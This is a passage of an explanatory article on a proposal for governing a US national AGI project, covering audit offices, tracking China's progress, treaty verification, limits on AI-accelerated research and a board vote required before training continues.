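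Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving the audit to a special inspector general, an official with legal powers to obtain records. The office's recent history is discouraging, since President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge found in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

A separate division for intelligence and crisis planning would track China's progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate it to justify rushing. It would also plan for a pause, including how to tell China about it and offer proof. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the division could be an office in the Defense Department. But if the department also ran the project, the same secretary would oversee both the estimates of China's progress and the effort to beat China. An office that reported to Congress as well would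 be harder to pressure.

**Treaty verification.** Engineers at a national laboratory would develop ways to check that other countries were obeying limits on AI, such as controls built into chips. According to one proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of work. She would keep this work separate from the main project, make it less secret, and let other countries take part. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions in 1988, while they were still rivals. A president could ignore the results, but could no longer argue that a treaty was impossible to check. Verification could also give leaders less reason to override the other safeguards, because they could confirm that the rival had stopped.

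**Limits on automated research.** The board would have to approve how much AI systems could speed up the project's work. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A commander in a hurry would probably want to relax this limit first, because it slows the project the most. It is also easy to relax gradually, by letting each reviewer check a little less.

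A determined president could probably defeat any one of these features, but would find it much harder to defeat a law that required a fixed number of votes, kept training stopped until the board cast them, and sent the risk estimates to Congress and the White House at the same time. The Navy's reactor programme had a similar advantage because its head answered to two departments.

Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that researchers cannot yet make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a law based on her rules would probably force the project to pause. Supporters who wanted the project in order to beat China would see this when they read the bill. Congress would be more likely to pass it before a crisis, while the pause still seemed distant. Similarly, teams in Intelligence Rising sometimes paused well before AGI, but none did so once they were ready to deploy it.
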